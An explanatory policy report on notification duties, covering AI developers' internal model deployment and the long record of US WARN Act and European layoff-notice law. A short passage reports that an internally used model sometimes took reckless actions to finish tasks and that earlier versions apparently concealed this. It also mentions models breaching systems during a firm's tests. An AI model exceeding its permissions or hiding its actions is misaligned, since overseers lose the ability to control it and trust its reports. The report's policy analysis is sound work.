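# Mandatory notice of AI deployment inside organisations

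## What is a notification duty, and when does it inform anyone?

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient about an action, without needing the recipient's permission. Legislatures impose such duties when an organisation's decisions could hurt people who would otherwise learn of them too late, such as workers about to lose their jobs or residents near a chemical plant. In 2025 California and New York extended the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) models that a company builds and runs for its own purposes.

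The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires the owner of a large American factory to tell its workers and the local community 60 days before closing it. Anthropic, an AI company, had no comparable duty to the public when it began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally in early 2026. Staff started using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, searchable data store. Some early-access customers were already trying the model by then. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

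Developers normally use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. They think this period has since shortened, though outsiders often cannot tell how long it lasted.

### Notice and related duties

Legislators have several ways to open an organisation's decisions to other people. The main difference between them lies in what the recipient can do.

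| Instrument | What the organisation must do | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the recipient about an action | Prepare, or use powers it already has; it cannot stop the action |
| Consultation | Inform a party and hear its view before deciding | Argue for a different decision and, under some laws, delay or block it |
| Impact assessment | Write a structured account of a system's expected effects and safeguards | Examine the organisation's reasoning, if the law gives the recipient a copy |
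| Registration | Put its name, and sometimes its systems, on an official list | Know whom to question |
| Approval | Obtain permission first | Refuse |

Many laws combine these. A European works council, which employees elect to represent them, has rights to information and consultation and sometimes a share in the decision. New York's RAISE Act pairs periodic notices with registration for large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (laws usually define them by their revenue and the computing power they use for training). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the register lists the companies but not the models each one runs internally. Drug regulation is much stricter. American drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing,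 so the agency knows about a drug long before any pharmacy stocks it.

### Two ways of deploying AI inside an organisation

"Deploying AI inside an organisation" covers two activities that raise different problems. One is workplace deployment, where an organisation uses AI on its own staff, applicants or operations, usually with a system bought from someone else. For example, a bank might buy software to rank job applicants. The people at risk are mostly those the software ranks, schedules or replaces, so they are the natural people to notify.

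Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. The possible harm extends well beyond the workforce, and notice usually goes to a government. A developer that used its own model to rank job applicants would fall into both categories, and might owe separate notices to different recipients.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limit the term to systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. They exclude off-the-shelf tools because such tools seldom pose severe risks. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that an exclusive definition misses released models that also do sensitive work inside the company. They instead count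 a model if it writes training code, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure. Under an exclusive definition, a developer could end its duty to report a model's in-house use by releasing the model to customers, even if the in-house version has far more access.

Four features make a developer's internal use a safety matter. The first is weaker safeguards. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with any request, because researchers need to see what the model can do without its restrictions. Kwon and Casper concede that there is a reason to tolerate this, since the users are employees in an environment the company controls rather than anonymous members of the public. That reasoning holds only if the company can trust every employee with access. Delaney and colleagues list insiders as one of two main sources of danger,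 along with the model acting harmfully on its own initiative.

An internal model may also have more access than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. It may be able to read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic came to give the model more permissions than it gave earlier models, with less frequent human involvement. The results were good most of the time, but on rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions of it seemed to conceal that they had done so.

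Internal models also help to build their successors. A flaw or sabotage in that work could pass into the next model through corrupted training data or code, and might be hard to find afterwards. Internal models do a considerable amount of this work. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average.

Finally, internal use produces none of the outside signals that follow a release. When a company sells a model, customers complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Regulators pick up much of this without asking the developer for anything. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal use, regulators face a circular problem, because a regulator with the power to demand documents must first know that there is something to ask about. Some models may never produce these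 signals. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping their rivals. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at the two companies had a different reason for keeping models in-house, namely that they considered them too dangerous to release.

### The seven parts of a notification regime

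Any law that requires notice has to settle whom it covers, what triggers a notice, what the notice contains, who receives it, when it is due, who verifies it, and what the consequences are.

Whether a notification duty applies usually depends on a threshold. The WARN Act starts at employers with 100 workers (Transparency Policy Project, *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions*), while AI laws tend to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but necessary. They advise governments to keep the ability to change what is measured, as well as the number, as the technology changes.

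A trigger is the event or threshold that makes a notice due. Closing a factory is a fairly clear trigger, but internal deployment often has no such moment, because a model can go from experiment to daily reliance without anyone deciding to "deploy" it. Many rules therefore also require a new notice after a material change, meaning a change large enough to need one under that rule. Kwon and Casper describe how this can fail. A developer assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily through February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the developer sets the criteria and judges each small step immaterial, no notice falls due between the scheduled reports.

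Charnock and colleagues propose four headings for a notice: what the model can do, what the company uses it for, what safeguards surround it and who governs it. Under these headings they list specific questions, such as how long the model works without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. If a rule requires only "a summary", whoever writes the notice decides which of these questions to answer.

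Who receives a notice affects how much detail a law can reasonably demand, because anyone can use the information in a public notice, including competitors and would-be thieves. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act require internal-use summaries, which are confidential periodic reports to the state on a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Notices may be due at regular intervals, as those summaries are, or they may be tied to an event and due before or after it.

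Verification is any check on a notice by someone other than its author. For example, American companies that sell shares to the public must have independent auditors examine their accounts, and a federal agency can punish misstatements. Consequence covers both the penalty for a missing or false notice and whatever a truthful notice enables the recipient to do. A law can impose heavy penalties without giving the recipient any way to act on the information.

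### When disclosure changes anything

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil give the best-developed account of why some disclosure laws work. They study what they call targeted transparency, meaning laws that compel organisations to disclose standardised facts to achieve a specific policy aim. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes the process as a six-step cycle: a law creates the disclosure system; organisations produce new information; users notice and weigh it; users act differently; the organisations notice the change in behaviour; and the organisations respond.

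Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show how a notice can change the behaviour of both the people who read it and the businesses that post it. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat, and some go elsewhere. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

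A break at any step stops the cycle, and Fung and colleagues attribute most breaks to habit. People and companies make most decisions by routine and ignore information that does not fit. On this view, disclosure works only if it becomes "embedded" in the routine decisions of both those who receive the information and those who disclose it. The information has to be worth having, comprehensible, and available to recipients in a usable form when and where they make the decision. The disclosing organisation has to see how recipients react and care about their reaction.

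They also distinguish between changing people's behaviour and achieving the law's aim. A shopper who reads a nutrition label and chooses biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has changed behaviour, but this does not help the law reduce heart disease.

Fung and colleagues applied the theory to eight American disclosure systems. They rated three highly effective (corporate financial reports, restaurant grades and data on mortgage lending), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, reports of toxic releases and labels on hazardous chemicals at work) and two ineffective (report cards on medical errors and plant-closing notices). The ratings are their own judgements, based on studies of uneven quality. The researchers also chose mature systems with strong public mandates, so the sample probably makes disclosure as a whole look more effective than it is.

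One of the eight cases, toxic-release reporting, bears closely on AI. The theory is mainly about information for the public, whereas an internal-use summary goes to a government office. Toxic-release reports were public, but hardly any home buyers, job seekers or investors came to use them regularly. Federal regulators quickly did, because they had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade but lacked reliable figures. A single expert recipient can therefore be enough, provided that it already has a decision to make and can use the information to make it. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn that governments should look to other tools where an agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure or where nobody agrees on what to measure.

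A duty to disclose can change an organisation's conduct before anyone reads the disclosure. Under toxic-release reporting, some manufacturers promised drastic cuts in emissions nearly a year before the first figures came out, although part of the later reduction reflected new ways of estimating emissions rather than real cuts.

### Five tests of a useful notice

A notice is a formality if filing it doesn't change what the recipient knows or does. Whether it is more than that depends on whether the recipient learns something new, learns it in time, gets enough detail, can check it, and can act on it.

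To inform a regulator, a notice must tell it something new, which rules out many filings. A regulator gains little from a register of well-known companies, or from a filing that repeats a safety policy already on the company's website.

Whether a notice is timely depends on who needs it and for what. In late July 2026 the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. This was prompt notice for the companies, but the public found out late, in stages over about seven weeks, with Google disclosing last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier notice also contains less detail. Had Anthropic sent a notice about Mythos Preview on 24 February, it could probably have reported little more than a 24-hour review and early signs of strong general ability.

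The right amount of detail varies with the reader. American employers must keep data sheets on hazardous chemicals where staff can consult them, and the studies that Fung and colleagues reviewed found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents. Chemical producers and their corporate customers, who had the expertise, found the same sheets useful. An expert regulator is more likely to get too little detail, such as a summary when it needs the test results behind it.

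The data sheets also show why a recipient needs a way to check notices. In one analysis, only about half of the sheets were at least partially accurate in every section. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify" for frontier AI, with independent checks on what developers report about safety. Without such checks, a regulator can compare a company's notice only with the company's earlier ones.

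Even an accurate and timely notice does little for someone with no options. Mortgage-lending data worked partly because bank regulators considered it when deciding whether to approve mergers, which gave banks a reason to listen when community groups complained. Workers who receive a plant-closing notice have no such leverage over their employer. Fung and colleagues found few documented cases in which an employer reversed a closure after giving notice, and the notice created no new jobs for the workers.

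## What have plant-closing notice laws achieved?

Congress passed the WARN Act in 1988 to give workers time to find another job or retrain, and to give state officials time to help them. Fung and colleagues rated plant-closing notices as ineffective, but this aim was narrower than preventing closures. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2013) reports that legislators had argued over the idea since 1973 and that President Reagan let the Act become law without signing it. Congress has made only small changes to the Act's terminology since it passed, so researchers have had more than three decades to observe how employers respond to the same rules.

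### Which job cuts require a notice

The *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* covers employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and most recent hires. Two kinds of event trigger a notice. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, in which at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is a cut without a shutdown in which at least 500 people lose their jobs at a single site, or at least 50 people who make up 33 per cent of the staff there.

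Suppose a site has 900 full-time staff and its owner lays off 250 of them. The owner owes no federal notice for a layoff of this size, because it is 28 per cent of the workforce and the duty begins at 33 per cent, which here is 297 people, or at 500 people. The owner would owe notice if the cut shut down a distinct department and at least 50 people lost their jobs as a result, because that counts as a plant closing. Employers must also add together smaller layoffs over any 90-day period, so laying off another 47 people two months later would trigger the duty unless the owner could show that the two cuts had separate causes.

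In one such case, in 1990, a manufacturer laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers, also 28 per cent, and owed them no notice. Morra (1993) described the case to a Senate subcommittee in *Dislocated Workers*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The single-site rule leaves another gap because employers do not have to add up job losses across sites. A company that laid off 40 people at each of 20 offices would cut 800 jobs without having to give notice. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal organisation that works on plant closings, says the rule suits modern workforces badly. He told Marr (2025), in *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts*, that the Act dates from a time when plants employed a couple of thousand people, and that Congress should update it for dispersed and remote staff.

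An employer that crosses a threshold must give 60 days' written notice to the affected workers or their union. It must also notify the local government and the state's dislocated worker unit, which helps people who have lost their jobs find work or training. The Department of Labor's regulations under the Act, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), require the notice to include details such as the location, the dates, the jobs affected and a contact at the company. They do not require the employer to explain why it is cutting jobs, so a federal notice need not mention AI even where AI is the cause.

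The regulations bar employers from meeting the notice requirement by printing a standard warning on every pay slip, or by issuing routine notices every few months so that one is always in force. Without these rules, a company could comply permanently without ever telling workers whether it planned a closing.

Employers may give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. A company that is closing a site may wait if it is seeking money or business that could save the site and reasonably believes that giving notice would scare off the lender or customer. The other two exceptions cover natural disasters and business events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as the sudden loss of a major contract. The employer must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice is late.

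### Enforcement by private lawsuit

Congress put no agency in charge of enforcing the Act. The Department of Labor writes the regulations, but it cannot sue employers and does not give opinions on individual cases. Workers, their unions and local governments have to sue in federal court, and the Act bars the courts from stopping a closure or layoff.

A worker who wins a lawsuit can recover back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days. An employer that fails to notify the local government also faces a penalty of up to $500 a day, but it can avoid this by paying its workers what it owes them within three weeks. A court may reduce either sum if the employer reasonably believed it was obeying the law.

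Employers have only a weak financial reason to comply. Most appeal courts that had ruled on the question by 2003 counted only working days when calculating back pay, about 42 in a 60-day period, according to GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003). A worker who earns $200 a day could therefore win $8,400. Had the employer given proper notice, it would have paid the same amount in wages and received 42 days of work. An employer that skips notice therefore loses that work if every worker sues and wins, but it can still save money if most never sue.

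There were few lawsuits at first. GAO knew of only 66 by the end of 1992. Lawyers told Morra that workers hesitated to sue because of legal fees, and that attorneys turned cases down because they could not tell in advance which had merit. Local officials worried that suing an employer would make their town look hostile to business. *Dislocated Workers* (1993), the full GAO report behind Morra's testimony, suggested that Congress let the Department of Labor enforce the Act. GAO now lists that suggestion as closed and not implemented.

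### How many employers give notice?

GAO twice checked compliance by comparing records. For the 1993 study, it used federal data on 1990 layoffs in 11 states to identify 149 closures that seemed to meet the Act's criteria. It then searched the files of the state dislocated worker units for matching notices and found none for 54 per cent of the closures.

Many of the notices that employers did send were late. GAO examined 397 notices from across the country and found that 29 per cent gave workers less than 60 days' notice, while 54 per cent reached the state offices less than 60 days ahead. Twenty notices arrived after the jobs had gone. Late notices are a problem because the state offices are supposed to visit a site and explain what help is available before the workers leave and become hard to find.

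For the second study, GAO asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia for every notice they had received about job cuts in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that collects employment data, compared the notices with its own list of 8,350 closures and mass layoffs.

| | Closures | Mass layoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in 2001 | 1,253 | 7,097 | 8,350 |
| Apparently subject to the Act | 1,026 (82%) | 948 (13%) | 1,974 (24%) |
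| Share of those events with a notice | 46% | 26% | 36% |

The one-third rule accounts for much of the difference between closures and layoffs. That rule alone excluded 3,210 layoffs affecting about 415,000 workers. The 24 per cent figure is probably a little low, because the Bureau also excluded 1,120 events where it did not know how many people the employer had on staff. Leaving those events out of the total would raise the share to 27 per cent.

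Employers gave notice of 717 of the 1,974 events that seemed to require it under the Act. In a separate sample of notices, GAO found that 68 per cent gave the full 60 days. If that rate also held for the 717, workers received timely notice of about a quarter of the 1,974 events, and of about 6 per cent of all the closures and mass layoffs on the Bureau's list.

These figures are an imprecise measure of lawbreaking. The Bureau matched notices to events by employer name and state, so it would have missed notices filed by a parent company under a different name. Confidentiality rules also prevented GAO from contacting the employers to check whether an exemption applied. Some employers had used lawful alternatives, such as paying workers instead of giving notice, or asking them to waive their rights in return for severance pay. Workers may be content with the money, but the state office still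 loses the time it needed to prepare.

Other employers may have designed their layoffs to avoid the Act. Lawyers told GAO that some employers dismissed people in waves to stay under the thresholds, and did it skilfully enough that workers could not easily tell whether anyone had violated their rights. Many more people were confused about the law. State offices received thousands of enquiries a year from employers asking whether it applied to them and workers asking whether it protected them.

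Yet employers also filed far more notices than the Act seems to require. In 2001 they filed 5,349, against 1,974 covered events, most of which appeared to go without notice. The Act encourages voluntary notice, and filing is an easy precaution for an employer that is unsure whether it has to. Some state officials told GAO that they also sent help in response to notices that were not required.

### Did the Act increase notice at all?

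Employers might have given even less notice without the Act, so a low compliance rate does not prove that it had no effect. In 1994 the economists John Addison and McKinley Blackburn analysed a government survey of people who had lost their jobs. The share who reported at least 30 days' written notice did not rise in the Act's first three years, and the economists concluded that its effect was small at most.

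Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, repeated the earlier study with surveys up to 2022, covering about 45,000 workers. They found that the share of workers with lengthy written notice rose just after the earlier study ended, from about 9 per cent in 1990–91 to about 20 per cent in 1992–93, and stayed near that level for the next three decades. It rose across the country at the same time, as one would expect if a federal law were responsible. The 20 per cent is not a compliance rate, since the survey includes many people whose employers did not have to give them notice.

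Fallick and colleagues think that employers took several years to respond because many did not understand the Act and others doubted whether anyone would enforce it. A third of the employers in GAO's survey had said that they were unaware of its provisions or unclear about them. Lawsuits began to increase in 1991, shortly before notice did. This timing fits the idea that employers started to comply once they saw others being sued, but does not prove it.

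Some states have passed stricter laws of their own. New York raised its notice period from 60 to 90 days in 2009, and the median notice there soon rose from close to 60 days to close to 90. The median did not rise in Illinois, which kept the 60-day period. In the three large states that Fallick and colleagues examined, laws that extended the duty to give notice to more employers or smaller layoffs had no visible effect on how many workers received it. Employers that already send notices can easily send them earlier, but newly covered employers first have to learn that the duty exists.

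Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, reach a more favourable conclusion about state laws. Using data from 1993 to 2019, they estimate that these laws raised a displaced worker's chance of receiving at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. This does not necessarily contradict Fallick and colleagues, who caution that their samples for individual states are small and that the extensions of coverage were modest, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

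### Does notice help workers find jobs?

Workers with notice can start looking for a job while they still have one. In *Advance Notice Provisions in Plant Closing Legislation*, Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson tested whether this helps, using a survey of displaced workers from January 1984, before the federal law existed. They found that workers with notice were more likely to avoid a spell without work. Notice may not explain the difference, though, because employers at that time mostly chose whether to give it, and those that did may have had workers with better prospects or helped them in other ways.

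About 47 per cent of the 251 employers who responded to GAO's survey also believed that notice had helped their workers find new jobs sooner. This is weak evidence, since former employers may know little about what their workers did next and have some interest in believing that they did well.

Changes in the law allow a better test because they alter how much notice workers receive for reasons unrelated to the workers themselves. Malik and Rabier use the state laws this way and estimate that lengthy notice reduces the chance of being jobless immediately after a layoff by 4 to 7 percentage points. Low-skilled workers benefited most. They are less sure about longer-term results. The state laws also changed the amount of notice only slightly, which makes the effect of notice hard to estimate precisely, so Malik and Rabier used additional methods.

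Evidence from Sweden is stronger. Collective agreements there entitle some workers to longer notice once they reach a certain age. Workers just above and just below that age are otherwise similar, so differences in their outcomes probably come from the extra notice. An early version of the study, *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, found that longer notice led to shorter periods without work and higher pay in the next job. A later version, *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024), attributes the higher pay to people searching while still employed. People who are still being paid can afford to turn down a poor offer.

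The Swedish study compared longer notice with shorter notice, so its results do not show how much 60 days' notice would benefit an American factory worker who would otherwise get none. They suggest that the basic idea behind the WARN Act is sound and that its main weakness is how few workers it reaches.

### What does notice cost employers?

Many economists object that compulsory notice makes layoffs more expensive. In 1990 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article on the Act that weighed this objection against the expected benefits for workers. Once staff know they are leaving, they may work less hard, and the best of them may go early. Customers and lenders may abandon a company that announces a closure. If employers expect these costs, they may be slower to hire, in which case some of the burden of protecting existing workers would fall on job seekers.

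In GAO's 1993 survey, 61 per cent of employers put the cost of the paperwork at under $500. Lost output was a more serious problem. Morra testified that 29 per cent of employers saw productivity fall after they gave notice, which some attributed to lower motivation, more use of paid leave or early departures. According to a summary of GAO's 1993 report, however, notice did not significantly reduce productivity. Both statements can be true, since most employers reported no decline, but the summary's conclusion may not hold for the 29 per cent that did.

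GAO interviewed another 23 employers for its 2003 report. Seventeen said that some staff had resigned after receiving notice, but only two called this a hardship. Two employers reported sabotage. The numbers are small, and both surveys covered only employers that had given notice. Employers that most feared the consequences may have avoided giving notice, and would not appear in the results. Neither survey could show whether companies had hired fewer people because of the law.

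The Swedish study found that longer notice reduced productivity (Stockholm University, *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity*, 2024). But its estimates suggest that the gains from faster and better job matches outweighed this loss, so total production rose. The study also found that employers required to give longer notice sometimes paid workers extra severance to leave sooner. This limits the cost of the rule, because an employer for whom notice is especially harmful can pay a worker to agree to leave early.

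On this evidence, the economists were right that notice has a cost, but it seems modest for most employers and smaller than the benefit to workers. The effect on hiring is the least certain part of this comparison.

### Using notices to predict unemployment

Congress intended each notice to help the people at one workplace. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, realised that the notices together might also show where the economy was heading. For *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2022), they collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states and added up how many workers employers expected to lay off each month.

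When this number rose in a state, the unemployment rate and claims for unemployment benefits tended to rise soon afterwards. The relationship was strongest over the following two months, which fits the 60-day notice period. For the years 2008 to 2019, adding the notices to a forecasting model improved its predictions of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead. Krolikowski and Lunsford can produce a figure from the notices about two weeks after a month ends, whereas the main official survey of layoffs takes two months.

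Notices work as an indicator even though they cover only about 1.5 per cent of private-sector layoffs and discharges. Forecasters do not need a notice for every layoff, as long as the number of notices rises and falls with total layoffs. Low compliance therefore matters much less to a forecaster than to a worker who receives no notice.

Notices are less useful as an indicator when events surprise employers too. The median notice fell to seven days in September 2001, after the terrorist attacks, and most notices in 2020 and 2021 gave about zero days. But the notices improved forecasts at the start of the 2020 recession because they still arrived sooner than other data.

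Journalists now follow the Cleveland figures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Notices of Impending Layoffs by US Companies Surged in October* (2025), employers notified about 39,000 workers in October 2025, and since 2006 the monthly total had been higher only in 2008, 2009, 2020 and May 2025. The Act made no provision for compiling the notices, and no federal agency collects them, so the two economists had to gather them from state websites, officials and internet archives, and remove revised versions to avoid counting the same workers twice. A bill introduced in 2019, the Fair Warning Act, would have created a public database.

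### Notifying the authority first in Europe

The European Union's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. An employer planning collective redundancies must consult the workers' representatives, usually the works council in Germany, and notify a public authority. The dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that notification. The authority is supposed to use this time to look for solutions to the problems the dismissals will cause, but it cannot forbid the dismissals.

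European employers must notify the authority of much smaller cuts than American employers must. A German site with 500 or more employees must give notice if it dismisses at least 30 people within 30 days. The owner of the 900-person site could lay off 250 people without federal notice in the United States, but would far exceed the German threshold. A European notification must also give the reasons for the redundancies, which the WARN Act does not require.

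An American employer can tell its workers and the state on the same day, but a German employer must notify the employment agency before it sends out any dismissal letters. The German requirement follows from *Junk v Kühnel* (2005), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a redundancy occurs when the employer gives a worker notice of dismissal, rather than when the job ends.

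The directive lets member states choose the penalty, and German courts chose a severe one. From 2012 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, treated a dismissal without a valid notification as void. The worker remains an employee, and the employer must keep paying wages until it dismisses the worker properly. In the United States, a dismissal without notice still stands, and the employer may owe at most 60 days' pay and benefits, plus a small penalty.

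If a missing or faulty notification makes a dismissal void, employers have a strong reason to notify and workers have a strong reason to look for mistakes. After Air Berlin collapsed, the airline notified an employment agency in Berlin that it was dismissing its pilots. In 2020 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the dismissal of a pilot based in Düsseldorf was void because the airline should have notified the agency there. Such a severe penalty can lead an employer to put more effort into making a notification legally sound than into making it useful to the agency.

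Some German judges came to think that voiding dismissals was too harsh a penalty for faulty notifications. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a related duty, to send the authority an early copy of the information given to workers' representatives, does not exist to protect individual workers. One division of the Federal Labour Court then proposed to end the penalty. Another asked the Court of Justice about a compromise, under which a dismissal would be on hold until the employer had notified the agency and waited 30 days.

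The Court of Justice rejected that compromise on 30 October 2025. In *Tomann* it held that an employer that has dismissed someone without notifying the authority cannot fix this by notifying it later and letting the original dismissal take effect after 30 days. The employer has to notify the authority and then dismiss the worker again. In *Sewel*, decided the same day, the Court held that a wrong or incomplete notification does not achieve its purpose merely because the authority raised no objection.

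## Do layoff notices reveal where AI replaces workers?

Federal WARN notices need not give reasons for layoffs, so they cannot show how many workers AI has replaced. New York has asked employers whether AI replaced workers since March 2025 and Connecticut has since October 2026, and California will start in 2027. All three use notices that employers already have to file, so the question adds little work for employers or for the state offices that receive the forms. But the answers cover only job cuts large enough to require a notice. In New York, the only state with a full year of results, no employer had answered yes.

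### New York's question

Employers filing a layoff notice in New York tick a box on the state's WARN form if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick it must identify the technology, such as AI or robotics. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025, and the state's Department of Labor added it to the form two months later. New York was the first state to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

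More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box, as National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

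Perhaps AI had not caused any mass layoffs in New York. But the form also makes it easy to answer no, because an employer that would rather not say yes can probably find a reading of the question under which no is true. The state added the question without amending its WARN statute, and lawyers disagree about what this means. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, while according to National Law Review, employers may wonder whether they have to answer it. It is also unclear whether technology must be the only cause of a layoff or can be one of several. The department had not defined "artificial intelligence" when Gutstein and Uddin wrote.

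By leaving the box blank, a company avoids a follow-up question and possible bad publicity, with no obvious downside. The department would struggle to prove that a blank box was wrong, because the evidence is inside the company. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

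### California's SB 951

California requires more detail under SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law applies when an employer that already owes a state WARN notice is cutting jobs "in whole or in substantial part" because AI or other automated technology is replacing them.

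The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires such a notice to state at the top, "This notice is for a technology displacement." The employer must give the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs substantially due to the technology. It must also describe the tasks the technology will take over and the category or type of system. The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices, and statewide totals every quarter.

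SB 951 does not change the rest of California's WARN law, including its coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Those thresholds are already lower than the federal ones. An employer must give notice if it lays off 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed at least 75 in the past year, whatever share of the staff is laid off. An employer that lays off 250 people at a 900-person site would have to give notice under California law but not under federal law.

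The law sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027 instead. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) gives that month as the start date of SB 947, a companion law on automated firing, so Giella may have confused the two laws.

SB 951 began as a much more ambitious bill, and CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) tracks how it changed. An early version would have required 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with more than 100 workers would also have had to offer displaced staff the first chance at other jobs in the company. Legislators later dropped both provisions and changed the test of causation more than once. The 22 June version covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by technology (Thomson Reuters, 2026), which would have excluded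 almost any layoff with a second cause. The final wording is broader.

The most important provision dropped from the bill was probably a duty to tell the state when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a role because of AI. Suppose an insurer has 300 claims handlers, 15 per cent of whom leave each year. If it stops replacing them because AI can do the work, it will have about 184 left after three years. It will have eliminated 116 jobs without laying anyone off, so it will owe no WARN notice under federal or California law. The enacted version instead requires the department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report may recommend requiring notice from employers that stop hiring, but it does not have to.

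California also relies on employers to judge the cause of their own layoffs. New York asks its question of every employer that files a notice, but a Californian employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause files an ordinary notice and does not have to explain why. The state cannot tell from that notice whether the employer considered AI's role carefully or at all, and SB 951 adds no specific penalty for leaving AI out.

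Connecticut's rule is part of a broader AI law, Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026. According to Giella, employers there must address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or another technological change. The law took effect in October, so it is too early to know whether employers will answer differently from those in New York.

### The Challenger count

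A private count gives a very different impression from New York's. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

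The 2025 figure is the fairer comparison with New York's results, which run from March 2025 to the spring of 2026. New York has about 6 per cent of American jobs, so if the 54,694 cuts had been spread evenly, roughly 3,300 would have been there. The real number may be lower, since many large technology companies are based on the West Coast, but New York's count of zero is still surprisingly low.

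Some of the gap reflects what each source covers. A company may announce thousands of job cuts across the country, to be made over several years and partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. But it files a WARN notice only for a particular group of layoffs at a particular time, and only if the group is large enough. Challenger counts only announced cuts, and announcements are voluntary, so its total leaves out any employer that replaces workers with AI without announcing it.

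Even an honest employer may not know what to report, because there is no agreed test of when AI has caused a layoff. A company might dismiss 200 customer service staff after losing some of its clients and buying an AI system, when it would have dismissed 120 of them without the system. AI contributed to the layoff, so the company should arguably tick New York's box. Whether 80 jobs out of 200 count as a "substantial part" in California is open to argument, though they would not have counted under the June draft of SB 951. The company would also have to guess how many staff it would have dismissed without AI.

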